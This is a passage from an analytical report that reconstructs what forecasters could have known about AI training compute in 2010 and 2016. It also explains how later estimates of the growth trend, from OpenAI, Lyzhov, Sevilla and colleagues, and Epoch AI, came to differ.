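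Legg also noted that a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10^13 FLOP/s when multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. He had read a paper in which weaker cards trained large deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network, about 100 times faster than CPUs did. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold back human-level AI. The main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, and he relied on neuroscience to answer it. His most likely date for human-level AI was 2025, his average was 2028, and his 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. He did not estimate how much computing any existing AI system had used in training.

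The date of this forecast's text is unusually well documented because a reader forwarded it to a mailing list on 8 December 2009, the day after it appeared. That copy lacks the graph, so the graph's data points need separate evidence.

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg traced his forecast to Kurzweil's 1999 book, which he read in about 2001. He said he had expected both computing and data to grow exponentially, so that in the 2020s developers could train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. The argument about data may well have been part of his thinking at the time, but it isn't in the 2009 post, and a recollection from 2023 doesn't belong in a reconstruction of the data available in 2010.

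### Raw material in papers on graphics chips

Forecasters in 2010 could also have read papers by researchers who had begun to train neural networks on graphics chips. In 2006, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard reported in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* that a graphics chip made their character recognition networks 3 to 4 times faster. In 2009, Scherer and Behnke reported in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* that they had sped up training about a hundredfold.

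*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) shows how much the speedup from a graphics card depended on the task. The card was 13 times faster than a dual-core CPU on a small network and 73 times faster on a large one. The largest network in that comparison had 45 million parameters, and the card processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day. For sparse coding, a different learning method, the card was only 5 to 15 times faster.

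They also compiled a table of parameter counts for four earlier networks, ranging from 1.6 million to 3.8 million, to compare with their own 100 million. They chose papers whose parameter counts they could reliably determine. The data set is very small and measures network size instead of computation, but it shows that researchers had started to compare systems by scale.

The most useful paper for estimating training compute is *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, March 2010). It lists the number of weights (parameters) and the hours of training for each of five networks trained on one graphics card. The best network had 12.1 million weights, trained for 114.5 hours and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, a record at the time. The paper also reports that the card made up to 5 × 10^9 weight updates per second, and more than 10^15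 per trained network.

A forecaster could have converted those numbers to FLOP. Each update takes about six operations, so 10^15 updates need at least 6 × 10^15 FLOP. At top speed, 114.5 hours of training allows at most 2.1 × 10^15 updates, or about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. These bounds give the training compute of the paper's best network to within a factor of two. The smallest network trained for only 23.4 hours, too short to reach 10^15 updates, so that figure must refer to the larger networks.

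Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. They had used an old training method and a plain network design, but far more computation than earlier researchers had available. A few months earlier, Legg had thought algorithms were now the main obstacle, so a forecaster at the end of 2010 could have found informed support for either view.

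### What later researchers calculated

OpenAI published the first series of retrospective estimates for these decades in 2019, when it extended its 2018 analysis of training compute back to 1959. It found that the compute used for well-known results doubled about every two years until 2012. Many old papers omit details of the computers involved, so OpenAI aimed only to estimate each early figure to within a factor of ten.

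Sevilla and colleagues nearly doubled the sample of early systems, from 10 to 19, and found a doubling time of 21.3 months between 1952 and 2010, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. Their fitted trend rises from 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP over that period. The paper's abstract gives the doubling time as roughly 20 months and its conclusion gives 18, but the figure in the main results is the better one to quote.

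Nobody in 2010 could have chosen the same 19 systems. A system had to learn from data, report experiments, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance through more than 1,000 citations or later historical importance. Sevilla and colleagues expect that adding more obscure systems would slightly lengthen the doubling time, since experiments that used little computing power are easier to find from recent decades than from earlier ones.

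The digit network of 2010 used at least 30 times the compute at the end of that fitted trend. With hindsight it looks like an early sign of faster growth, but a forecaster who had worked out both numbers in 2010 could reasonably have taken it for an outlier.

### Why the two histories differ

Moravec's chart and its later extension imply that the speed of AI computers rose 1,000-fold between 1960 and 2000. Doubling every 21.3 months over those forty years gives 22.5 doublings, or about 6-million-fold growth. OpenAI's rounder doubling time of two years gives about million-fold growth. The statistical uncertainty in the backcast is too small to explain the difference, since even a doubling time of 29 months gives 85,000-fold growth.

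Moravec's series measures computing speed, while training compute is speed multiplied by running time and by the number of machines. We can check whether this difference explains the gap by calculating how long a typical AI computer would have needed to do the amount of training given by the backcast trend. The table extends that trend backwards from 2 × 10^14 FLOP in 2010 and counts one instruction as one FLOP.

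| Year | Speed of a typical AI computer (Moravec) | Training compute on the trend (Sevilla and colleagues) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1 MIPS | 7 × 10^5 FLOP | 0.7 seconds |
| 1990 | 1 MIPS | 8 × 10^10 FLOP | 22 hours |
| 2000 | 1,000 MIPS | 4 × 10^12 FLOP | 67 minutes |

All three times are practical. The true times for 1960 were probably longer, because computers that year ran at 0.1 to 1 MIPS and floating-point arithmetic could take several instructions. Even so, early learning programs used a tiny fraction of the computation their computers could do in a day. Researchers could therefore have increased training compute 100,000-fold by 1990 just by running equally fast computers for longer.

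Falling prices made longer runs affordable. Researchers who shared a million-dollar machine in 1970 could rarely use it for a whole day, but those with a personal workstation could leave it running all weekend. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen networked machines for weeks over the holidays. Longer runs may also explain why OpenAI found little trace of AI's funding slumps in the compute used for training, even though Moravec blamed a lack of money for 30 years of slow computers. Spending less on each machine kept it slow but didn't stop researchers from running it for longer.

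Differences between the samples could in principle produce a gap of the same size. Computing power for chess grew ten-million-fold in 40 years, which is a doubling every 21 months, almost exactly the backcast rate. But Deep Blue would not qualify for the backcast, because its makers tuned how it evaluated positions with grandmasters' help instead of having it learn. By Moravec's account, few other AI projects had comparable machines. Within the backcast, choosing large systems over typical ones also makes little difference to the growth rate. The ten systems that set records for training compute have a doubling time of 19.9 months.

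Longer runs are therefore enough to explain the gap, and the choice of systems probably matters less. To estimate more firmly how much each contributed, we would need to know which computer each of the 19 systems used and for how long, since some landmark programs surely ran on better machines than the typical laboratory had.

Moravec's chart also shows slower growth than the backcast before 1990 and much faster growth afterwards, rising 1,000-fold in the 1990s while the backcast rises only 50-fold. A forecaster in 2010 who extended the chart's latest trend would have expected another 1,000-fold increase by 2020, compared with 50-fold from the backcast, had it been available. Training compute grew faster than either rate after 2010, so the chart would have given the better forecast despite being the cruder series. This was largely luck, because the chart tracked the speed of single computers,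 and much of the later growth came from using many chips at once.

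## Training compute, as seen from 2016

Between 2012 and 2016, the training compute of the best-known AI systems rose several hundredfold, mostly because researchers learned to train one network on many graphics chips at once. No one is known to have published a series showing this by the end of 2016. The narrow information set contains only a chart of network size and a slide comparing two pairs of systems. A forecaster who gathered data could have estimated training compute for at least seven systems, but the growth rate they calculated would have depended heavily on a few choices.

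### A textbook chart of network size

The chart comes from a 2016 textbook on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It plots the number of neurons, or simple processing units, in 20 networks, from the 1958 perceptron to GoogLeNet, a 2014 image recognition network. According to the text, networks had doubled in size about every 2.4 years since researchers introduced hidden units, the neurons between a network's input and its output. At that rate, they would not have as many neurons as the human brain until at least the 2050s.

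A draft whose text dates it to 2015 gives the same rate and the same 20 networks, so either version can supply the figure for a 2016 vintage. Other numbers changed, such as the best error rate in the main image recognition contest, which is 6.5% in the draft and 3.6% in the later text.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to training compute, which depends on how many connections the network has and how many examples it processes. The same chapter has separate charts of connections per neuron and data set size. A reader could have combined the three measures for a crude idea of how training compute was growing, but the textbook doesn't.

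Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, compiled in 2021 from 139 systems, gives a doubling time for parameters of 18 to 24 months, estimated by eye, from 2000 until some time between 2016 and 2018. That is 32- to 100-fold growth over ten years, compared with 18-fold in the textbook.

The two rates may both be right, because they measure different things. If every layer of a fully connected network gets twice as many neurons, the number of connections between layers quadruples, so parameters would double every 1.2 years if neurons doubled every 2.4. If each neuron instead keeps the same number of connections, both double every 2.4 years. Epoch AI's range lies between these two cases. The samples also differ, since Epoch AI included some statistical models that aren't neural networks and favoured papers whose parameter counts were easy to find.

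Neither series would have shown a forecaster that growth in training compute had sped up. Epoch AI found no break in the growth of model size around 2011 and 2012, when deep learning took off. But Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew about four times as fast after about 2010 as before, doubling in less than six months.

### A chip maker's slide

The closest thing to a published comparison of training compute was a talk that William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, gave at Berkeley on 19 October 2016. *High-Performance Hardware for Machine Learning* (Dally, 2016) compared two image recognition networks and two speech recognition systems. The slides are still on the Berkeley course's website.

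| System | Year | Operations shown | Hours of training data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1.4 billion | – | About 16% |
| ResNet | 2015 | 22.6 billion | – | About 3.5% |
| Deep Speech 1 | 2014 | 80 billion | 7,000 | About 8% |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | 465 billion | 12,000 | About 5% |

For the image networks, the slide shows a 16-fold larger model. This figure compares the operations needed to process one image and leaves out how many images each network was trained on. For the speech systems, the slide shows ten times as many "training ops". Multiplying each system's operations by its hours of data gives the same ratio: (465 × 12,000) ÷ (80 × 7,000) ≈ 10.

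The slide doesn't state what the 80 and 465 billion operations refer to. They may be the total operations performed on each second of audio during training. If so, training Deep Speech 2 took 465 billion × 12,000 × 3,600, or 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP. *Scaling of Machine Learning* (Dally, March 2018) gives exactly that total for the system. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that Nvidia may have worked out the total by 2016.

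A forecaster could have taken two very different growth rates from the 2016 slide. A 16-fold increase in three years is a doubling every nine months, while a tenfold increase in one year is a doubling every 3.6 months. The first rate doesn't account for the length of training, and the second is based on two systems, both from Baidu.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

A forecaster who wanted totals for more systems could have used either of two methods that OpenAI set out when it published its trend in 2018. The first counts the operations. For each connection, a network multiplies a number by a weight and adds the result to a running sum, which makes one add-multiply, or two FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. This gives the formula:

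training compute = add-multiplies per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

AlexNet, the image recognition network whose victory in a 2012 contest drew wide attention to deep learning, needed about 0.75 billion add-multiplies for each image. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs, or passes through all the training data. The total is 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90, or about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. These rounded inputs give 0.0056 petaflop/s-days, slightly more than OpenAI's figure of 0.0054.

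The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.00158 petaflop/s. OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that the program achieves), based on its own experience, and got 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

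The two methods agree closely partly because the guess about utilisation was good. They would agree exactly if the assumed utilisation equalled the counted operations divided by the chips' peak capacity. That ratio is about 32% for both AlexNet and VGG, an image network from 2014. It is 61% for Deep Speech 2 and 24% for Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 Google project. OpenAI assumed 50% for Deep Speech 2 instead of its usual 33%, which brought the two estimates closer together.

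A forecaster in 2016 could have calculated the 32% utilization rate from AlexNet, without OpenAI's experience, and applied it to papers that gave only the hardware and training time. OpenAI warns that this hardware method can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Operation counts can differ by a factor of two depending on the unit. For ResNet, Microsoft's image network, OpenAI uses 11.4 billion add-multiplies per image and Dally shows 22.6 billion FLOP. These counts nearly agree, because each add-multiply is two FLOP. Anyone who put Dally's figure into the formula above without halving it would double the estimate.

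### Seven systems from 2012 to 2016

The table shows the results of these methods for seven systems. Besides those already described, it includes GNMT, Google's neural translation system; Xception, an image network by François Chollet of Google; and Neural Architecture Search, a program that designs networks by training thousands of candidates and learning from their scores. Each doubling time is measured from AlexNet, which is dated September 2012 and set at 0.0056 petaflop/s-days, midway between the two estimates.

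| System | Date public | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Doubling time since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.0054–0.0058 | – |
| VGG | September 2014 | 0.10 | 5.8 months |
| ResNet | December 2015 | 0.12 | 8.9 months |
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 0.30 | 6.8 months |
| GNMT, research version | September 2016 | 2.4 | 5.5 months |
| GNMT, adjusted for production data | September 2016 | 79 | 3.5 months |
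| Xception, trained on ImageNet | October 2016 | 0.5 | 7.5 months |
| Xception, trained on JFT | October 2016 | 5.0 | 5.0 months |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 20 | 4.2 months |

About two-thirds of the growth in training compute from AlexNet to the research version of GNMT, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from using more chips. According to OpenAI's inputs, the number of graphics processors rose 48-fold, from 2 to 96, while peak speed per processor rose 5.4-fold and training time 1.6-fold, for a combined increase of 420-fold. A forecaster who knew only how fast chips were improving would therefore have missed most of this growth.

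The estimates are reconstructed, so they belong only in the wider information set, and only if their inputs were public by 31 December 2016. Dally's slides show that the operation counts for AlexNet and ResNet were public by October of that year, as was the figure of 12,000 hours of audio for Deep Speech 2. The slides also reproduce a page of Baidu's paper reporting that every training run used 8 or 16 graphics processors. OpenAI's hardware estimate for Deep Speech 2 assumes 16.

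Many of the other inputs for AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and GNMT, including numbers of epochs, training times and chip types, come from OpenAI's account of the original papers. The ledger should list them as provisional until someone finds them in versions of those papers from before the cutoff.

The first version of *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) dates from 5 November 2016. Zoph and Le report training 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors, with 50 epochs for each network and 12,800 iterations in all. They held back 5,000 of the 50,000 images to test the networks, so each network trained on 45,000. OpenAI used all 50,000 in its calculation and got 22 petaflop/s-days. Using 45,000 instead lowers the estimate to 20.

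OpenAI also estimated 31 petaflop/s-days from the hardware used, which was K40 chips running for 28 days. The first version's description of the image experiment gives neither the duration nor the type of chip, so this estimate should stay out of the 2016 vintage unless another source from that year gives both.

The counted estimate depends on OpenAI's figure of 10 billion add-multiplies per network, which isn't in the paper either. A forecaster could have roughly estimated this figure from one of the networks that the search produced, which has 4.2 million parameters. It processes images of 32 by 32 pixels without shrinking them along the way, so it uses each weight at about 1,024 positions, or about 4.3 billion add-multiplies per image. Using that number would lower the total from 20 to 8.6 petaflop/s-days and lengthen the doubling time since AlexNet from 4.2 to 4.7 months.

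*Xception* (2016) reports that each network trained on 60 K80 processors, and that training took about three days on ImageNet, the standard public collection of labelled photographs, and more than a month on JFT, a much larger collection held by Google. The paper appeared in October 2016, but a later version dates from April 2017, so the first version has to be checked for the same wording.

### The adjustment for Google's translation system

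GNMT affects the endpoint calculation most because its two estimates differ by a factor of about 32. The lower estimate is for a research model trained for nine days on 96 K80 processors. At 33% utilisation, that is 2.4 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI estimated the training compute of the model that Google used in its translation service. It reasoned that this model had 100 to 1,000 times as much training data but went through the data once instead of ten times, so training would take 10 to 100 times as much computation. OpenAI used the geometric mean, √(10 × 100) ≈ 32, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days.

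The adjustment is reasonable if the aim is to find the largest training runs of the time, but it is a guess about a model whose training time OpenAI doesn't report. The multiplier of 10 gives a doubling time since AlexNet of 4.0 months, and the multiplier of 100 gives 3.1 months. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the information about production data came from the published paper or from Google's researchers. It confirmed most of its estimates with the original authors, which an outside forecaster might not have been able to do.

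A 2016 vintage should therefore use 2.4 as its main figure. The ledger can list 79 as a later value and attribute the change to a new definition, since the two numbers describe different training runs. If the September 2016 paper turns out to contain both the amount of production data and the number of passes, the wider information set could also include the higher estimate as an alternative.

Dally's 2018 slides give another number for Google translation, 100 exaFLOP (10^20 FLOP), or about 1.2 petaflop/s-days. That is half of OpenAI's lower estimate and nearly one-seventieth of the higher one. But the slide dates the system to 2017 and lists 8.7 billion parameters, so it may not describe the September 2016 system. For ResNet and Deep Speech 2, Dally's totals are 0.08 and 0.23 petaflop/s-days, both within a factor of 1.5 of OpenAI's counts.

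### How much the trend depends on the choices

A forecaster working at the end of 2015 would have found that training compute doubled every 6.8 months between AlexNet and Deep Speech 2, or 3.4-fold growth a year. Adding the research version of GNMT nine months later would have shortened the doubling time to 5.5 months, or 4.6-fold growth a year. With OpenAI's adjustment, it would have been 3.5 months, or 11-fold growth a year.

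A doubling time calculated from two systems is especially sensitive to the choice of endpoint. ResNet and Deep Speech 2 both appeared in December 2015, but the doubling time from AlexNet is 8.9 months with ResNet and 6.8 with Deep Speech 2. If the research estimate for GNMT were too low or too high by a factor of two, the corrected doubling time would be 4.9 or 6.2 months, respectively. The date used for AlexNet also matters slightly. Counting from December 2012, when its developers presented their paper, shortens the two main results from 6.8 and 5.5 months to 6.3 and 5.1.

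Fitting a line through the logarithms of all the estimates uses more of the data, but the result still depends on which systems the forecaster includes.

| Systems in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The four systems up to December 2015 | 7.8 months | 2.9-fold |
| All seven, research GNMT, Xception on JFT | 4.9 months | 5.4-fold |
| All seven, adjusted GNMT, Xception on JFT | 4.3 months | 7.0-fold |
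| Six, without Neural Architecture Search, research GNMT, Xception on JFT | 5.6 months | 4.4-fold |
| Six, without Neural Architecture Search, research GNMT, Xception on ImageNet | 6.8 months | 3.4-fold |

There are good arguments for counting either Xception run. The longer one, on JFT, used more compute, though Google stopped it before it finished. *Xception* estimates that full training on JFT would have taken more than three months. The shorter run, on ImageNet, allows a more consistent comparison because AlexNet, VGG and ResNet used the same data set.

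Neural Architecture Search is a harder case because its total covers the training of many networks. Training one candidate took only 1/12,800 of that total, or about 0.0016 petaflop/s-days, which is less than a third of what AlexNet took. Zoph and Le trained the final network for longer, but it was still a small network learning from small images. Counting the whole search is right for measuring how much computing Google was willing to use for one result, but the system should probably be left out when tracking the size of individual training runs.

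Hindsight also affects which systems are on the list. All seven come from a 2018 analysis in which OpenAI included only fairly famous results that had needed unusually heavy computation when they appeared and whose training compute it could work out from the published details. Two of them had been public for less than three months on 31 December 2016, so a forecaster then could hardly have foreseen how well known they would become.

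A list chosen for scientific importance would have looked very different. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, used about 0.00003 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's count, some 200 times less than AlexNet, although it came later. The first paper on generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing images, used less than 0.006 in June 2014, no more than about what AlexNet had used almost two years earlier. Including such systems would have scattered the data enough to hide much of the trend. A forecaster needed to follow only the systems that used the most computing, a rule that seems obvious mainly to someone who already believes that computing drives progress.

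### What today's data give for the same years

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to the training compute of 20 systems from 2010 to 2016 and found a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 8.5 months. The figure is pseudo-real-time because they chose the systems and estimated their compute years later. It is very close to the 5.5-month doubling time calculated from AlexNet to the research version of GNMT.

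The match is less impressive than it looks because the fitted line ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 0.035 petaflop/s-days, which is below ResNet and nearly 70 times below even the lower estimate for GNMT. The table with this result has a second period that starts in 2016, so the large systems of that year probably fall there. If so, the fairer comparison is with the reconstructed data up to December 2015, which give 6.8 months from AlexNet to Deep Speech 2 and 7.8 months for the line through four systems. Both are slower than the pseudo-real-time rate but within its interval.

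Sevilla and colleagues argue that a separate group of very large systems appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo and using about 100 times as much compute as the rest. This may also explain why adding the systems of 2016 speeds up the trend so much, since a line from AlexNet to one of these systems would combine ordinary growth with a jump between the groups. The researchers admit that they first sorted systems into the two groups by intuition and that other readings of the data are possible. A forecaster in 2016 had only a handful of such systems and couldn't have known whether they were outliers, the start of a new trend or a sign that the whole field was accelerating.

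The width of the interval is the more useful result for judging forecasts. Even with 20 systems and years of later work, the data are compatible with growth of 2.7-fold to 8.4-fold a year. The lines fitted to the reconstructed series give a similar range, from 2.9-fold to 7.0-fold. A forecaster who gave a single precise doubling time in 2016 would have been overconfident, even if the figure later proved correct.

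### Who had a reason to build the series

Several people had already argued that computing limited progress. In December 2015, the tutorial *High-Performance Hardware for Machine Learning* (Dally, 2015) quoted a claim from a paper on faster algorithms that the speed at which computers could run neural networks was holding back progress. It then warned that larger models needed more computing just as Moore's law had stopped providing it. Dally's employer, Nvidia, sells the chips that meet this need, so it had a commercial reason both to track training compute and to stress its importance.

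People who did not sell chips made similar points. Dally's 2016 slides quote Serkan Piantino, an engineering director at Facebook's AI laboratory, who credited most of the recent major advances to powerful graphics processors and huge data sets. The deep learning textbook suggests that the training methods of the 1980s had appeared to fail mainly because the computers of the time were too slow to test them properly. Brundage had called for data that would let models of AI progress treat hardware as a separate variable.

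Researchers did not routinely measure the total computation used to train each system. When Zoph and Le compared their image networks with earlier ones, their table listed depth, number of parameters and error rate, but not computation. They did mention that their network ran 1.2 times faster than its closest rival. Researchers treated computation as something to minimize, and papers that reported the number of chips and days usually did so in a short passage on training.

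Most of the growth came from spreading training runs over more chips. OpenAI later described 2014 to 2016 as a period when doing so brought diminishing returns, which limited the value of very large runs. A forecaster who heard this from researchers at the time could also reasonably have expected the growth to slow.

The calculations would have been easy. Estimating AlexNet's training compute takes a few minutes with either method, and the whole series would take perhaps a few days, mostly to find the number of epochs and the chip types in papers. Dally had come close to a trend by multiplying operations by hours of data for two speech systems. A forecaster needed to do the same for more systems and plot the totals against time.

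## How training-compute trends were revised after 2018

OpenAI plotted training compute against time in May 2018, about 17 months after the 2016 cutoff. Its chart covered 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017. Later researchers found slower growth, mostly because they chose different systems and years, and partly because they used new estimates for individual systems.

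The first version of OpenAI's post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, while the current version gives 3.4. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, posted on 17 May 2018, quotes the original wording and the chart's caption, which gives the fitted line a doubling time of 3.43 months. OpenAI therefore probably corrected the rounding without changing the estimate.

In April 2021, Alex Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the trend had ended around when OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled around ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. By then, a system on the trend line would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

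In February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues used a much larger sample and estimated that training compute doubled every 5.7 months. In May 2024, Epoch AI repeated their analysis with 333 estimates for the years since 2010, up from 98. It reported that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models and 5.3 for frontier models. Epoch AI classes models as notable for their citations, record results, historical importance or wide use. In that article, frontier models are those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

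Epoch AI's current chart covers 428 notable models up to September 2025. Its accompanying text gives growth of 4.4 times a year, while the results table gives 4.7 times (90% confidence interval 4.3 to 5.2), so one of the two is probably out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, covers only frontier language models and finds fivefold growth a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold).

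| Source | Date public | Systems and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2018 | 15 well-known systems, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11-fold |
| Lyzhov | April 2021 | Largest systems, 2018–2020 | Over 24 months | Under 1.4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | February 2022 | 72 systems, excluding very large ones, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | February 2022 | 16 very large systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
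| Epoch AI | May 2024 | Notable models, 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold |
| Epoch AI | May 2024 | Ten largest at release, 2010–2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3-fold |
| Epoch AI | Current chart | 428 notable models, 2010–2025 | 5.4 months | 4.7-fold |
| Epoch AI | November 2026 | Five largest language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

Over five years, training compute would grow about 180,000-fold at OpenAI's rate and about 1,500-fold with the 5.7-month doubling time. But few of the rows cover the same kind of system over the same years, so most of the differences between them are not revisions as economists use the term.

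### Why 3.4 months became 5.7

Sevilla and colleagues examined why their result differed from OpenAI's. Their analysis included more systems, covered a longer period, and separately treated a group of very large systems, which they call large-scale. To compare the effects of these differences, they fitted new trends starting with AlexNet and split the data at AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in December 2017. (Their text gives December 2018, but their table gives the correct year.) The doubling times below are in months, with 95% intervals.

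| Period | All systems | Regular-scale systems | Large-scale systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 – December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 3.0 (2.1–3.5), from 2015 |
| December 2017 – February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
| September 2012 – February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2), from 2015 |

The larger sample explains little of the change in the estimated doubling time. Over the period OpenAI studied, a sample of 31 systems gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI got from 15. Extending the period to 2022 lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, even with all systems in a single group.

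Removing the large-scale systems before extending the period changes how much each step contributes. The doubling time rises from 3.7 to 4.5 months over OpenAI's period, and extending the period accounts for the rest of the increase to 5.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues write that either step is enough to explain the difference. Their table supports this for extending the period. Removing the large-scale systems alone accounts for less than half the increase, although the interval around 4.5 months includes 5.7.

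In the table, growth over the whole period is slower than in either half, which can happen because the two fitted lines don't meet. The earlier line, fitted to all systems, reaches 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later line starts at 5 × 10^19, or 20 times lower. If the lines met, growth in the two halves would give an overall doubling time of about 4.1 months, so the drop between them accounts for most of the slowdown to 5.7 months. Among regular-scale systems the drop is fivefold, so the very large systems at the end of OpenAI's period explain part of it. The rest may reflect a change in which other systems the sample contains, or chance.

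Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the data as two separate trends. They argue that some companies suddenly became willing to spend far more, and cite rough outside cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. But for all systems in the period OpenAI studied, the interval for the doubling time runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, so even in 2018 the data could not have ruled out the slower rate.

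### Two Go programs at the end of the line

Much of the trouble comes from AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another version of DeepMind's Go program. By the estimates of the time, each used over ten times as much training compute as any system before them, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*. Their effect on a trend depends on where they fall in the period, as the formula for the slope of a fitted line shows:

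slope = Σ (date − average date) × (log compute − average log compute) ÷ Σ (date − average date)²

An unusually high point raises the slope of a fitted trend if it falls after the average date and lowers it if it falls before. Suppose 15 systems appear at equal intervals over five years, and their training compute doubles exactly every 5.7 months. If the last two had used ten times as much compute, the fitted doubling time would fall to 4.7 months. If 15 more systems then followed the original trend, the two high points would be near the middle of the series and the fitted doubling time would return to 5.7 months. A fit to only the two high points and the 13 systems after them would give 7.2 months.

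OpenAI's chart ended with the Go programs, and Lyzhov measured growth from about the time they appeared. On the figures then available, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so the following years looked almost flat. Lyzhov was right that OpenAI's rate had not continued, but growth from one exceptional system to the next is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

Epoch AI ran its 2024 analysis with and without the two programs. Frontier training compute grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to 2024 in both versions, because the programs fall near the middle of that period. After a break in the trend around the start of 2018, it grew 3.3 times a year with them and 4.2 times without. Sevilla and colleagues had found a smaller effect of the same kind among systems that set a record for training compute. For 2016 to 2022, leaving out the two programs shortened the doubling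 time from 8.5 to 7.5 months. It also raised the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because some later systems that had used less compute than the two programs now counted as records.

Some slowdown remains even after excluding the Go programs. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, when they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. It isn't confident in this explanation, and the size and date of the slowdown depend on how one fits the trend.

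### What counts as training a Go program

Epoch AI has since lowered its training-compute estimates for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* gave both programs more than 10^23 FLOP. This is consistent with OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's current chart gives 3.4 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Master and 6.5 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Zero, which is more than 200 times less than OpenAI's figure. The chart's changelog doesn't mention the change.

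A narrower definition of training would explain the reduction. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both learned from games that computers played, and generating those games took most of the computing. AlphaZero ran its network about 800 times to choose each move in a practice game, while learning from one position takes about as much computing as three runs, counting the backward pass. If each position was used for learning once, playing the games took roughly 270 times as much computing as learning from them. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero fell more than 200-fold, which is about what one would expect if Epoch AI stopped counting the games. According to its documentation, Epoch AI calculates training compute from chip-hours or from "backpropagation gradient updates", and a count of updates would leave the games out.

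Both definitions are reasonable. The higher figure measures how much computing DeepMind was willing to use for one result, and the lower one is more comparable with AlexNet, whose developers trained it on an existing set of photographs.

With the new figure, training compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and the doubling time between the two systems rises from 3.3 to 5.8 months. The stall that Lyzhov saw also disappears. In Epoch AI's current data, the largest known system at the start of 2018 used 22 times as much training compute as the largest at the start of 2015, and the largest in April 2021 used 47 times as much as the largest at the start of 2018. That is about 4.5 doublings in the first period, compared with about ten in Lyzhov's analysis, and 5.5 in the second, compared with less than one.

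The even split of doublings between the two periods depends on GNMT, Google's translation system, which has the highest training compute in these data at the start of 2018. Its compute figure includes OpenAI's guess about the production version. Without GNMT, there are about three doublings in the first period and seven in the second, which would be an acceleration.

### What "frontier" meant in 2022 and 2024

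In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues counted a system as large-scale if its training compute, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within about two years of it. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 lengthened the doubling time for large-scale systems only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

In 2024, Epoch AI replaced this rule with one that selects systems that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, partly because the older rule was more sensitive to outliers and to systems with little compute. When Epoch applied both rules to the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, compute grew by a factor of 3.7 a year under the old rule and 5.3 under the new one. Over ten years, these rates would produce about 480,000-fold and 17-million-fold growth, a 36-fold difference due entirely to the choice of rule.

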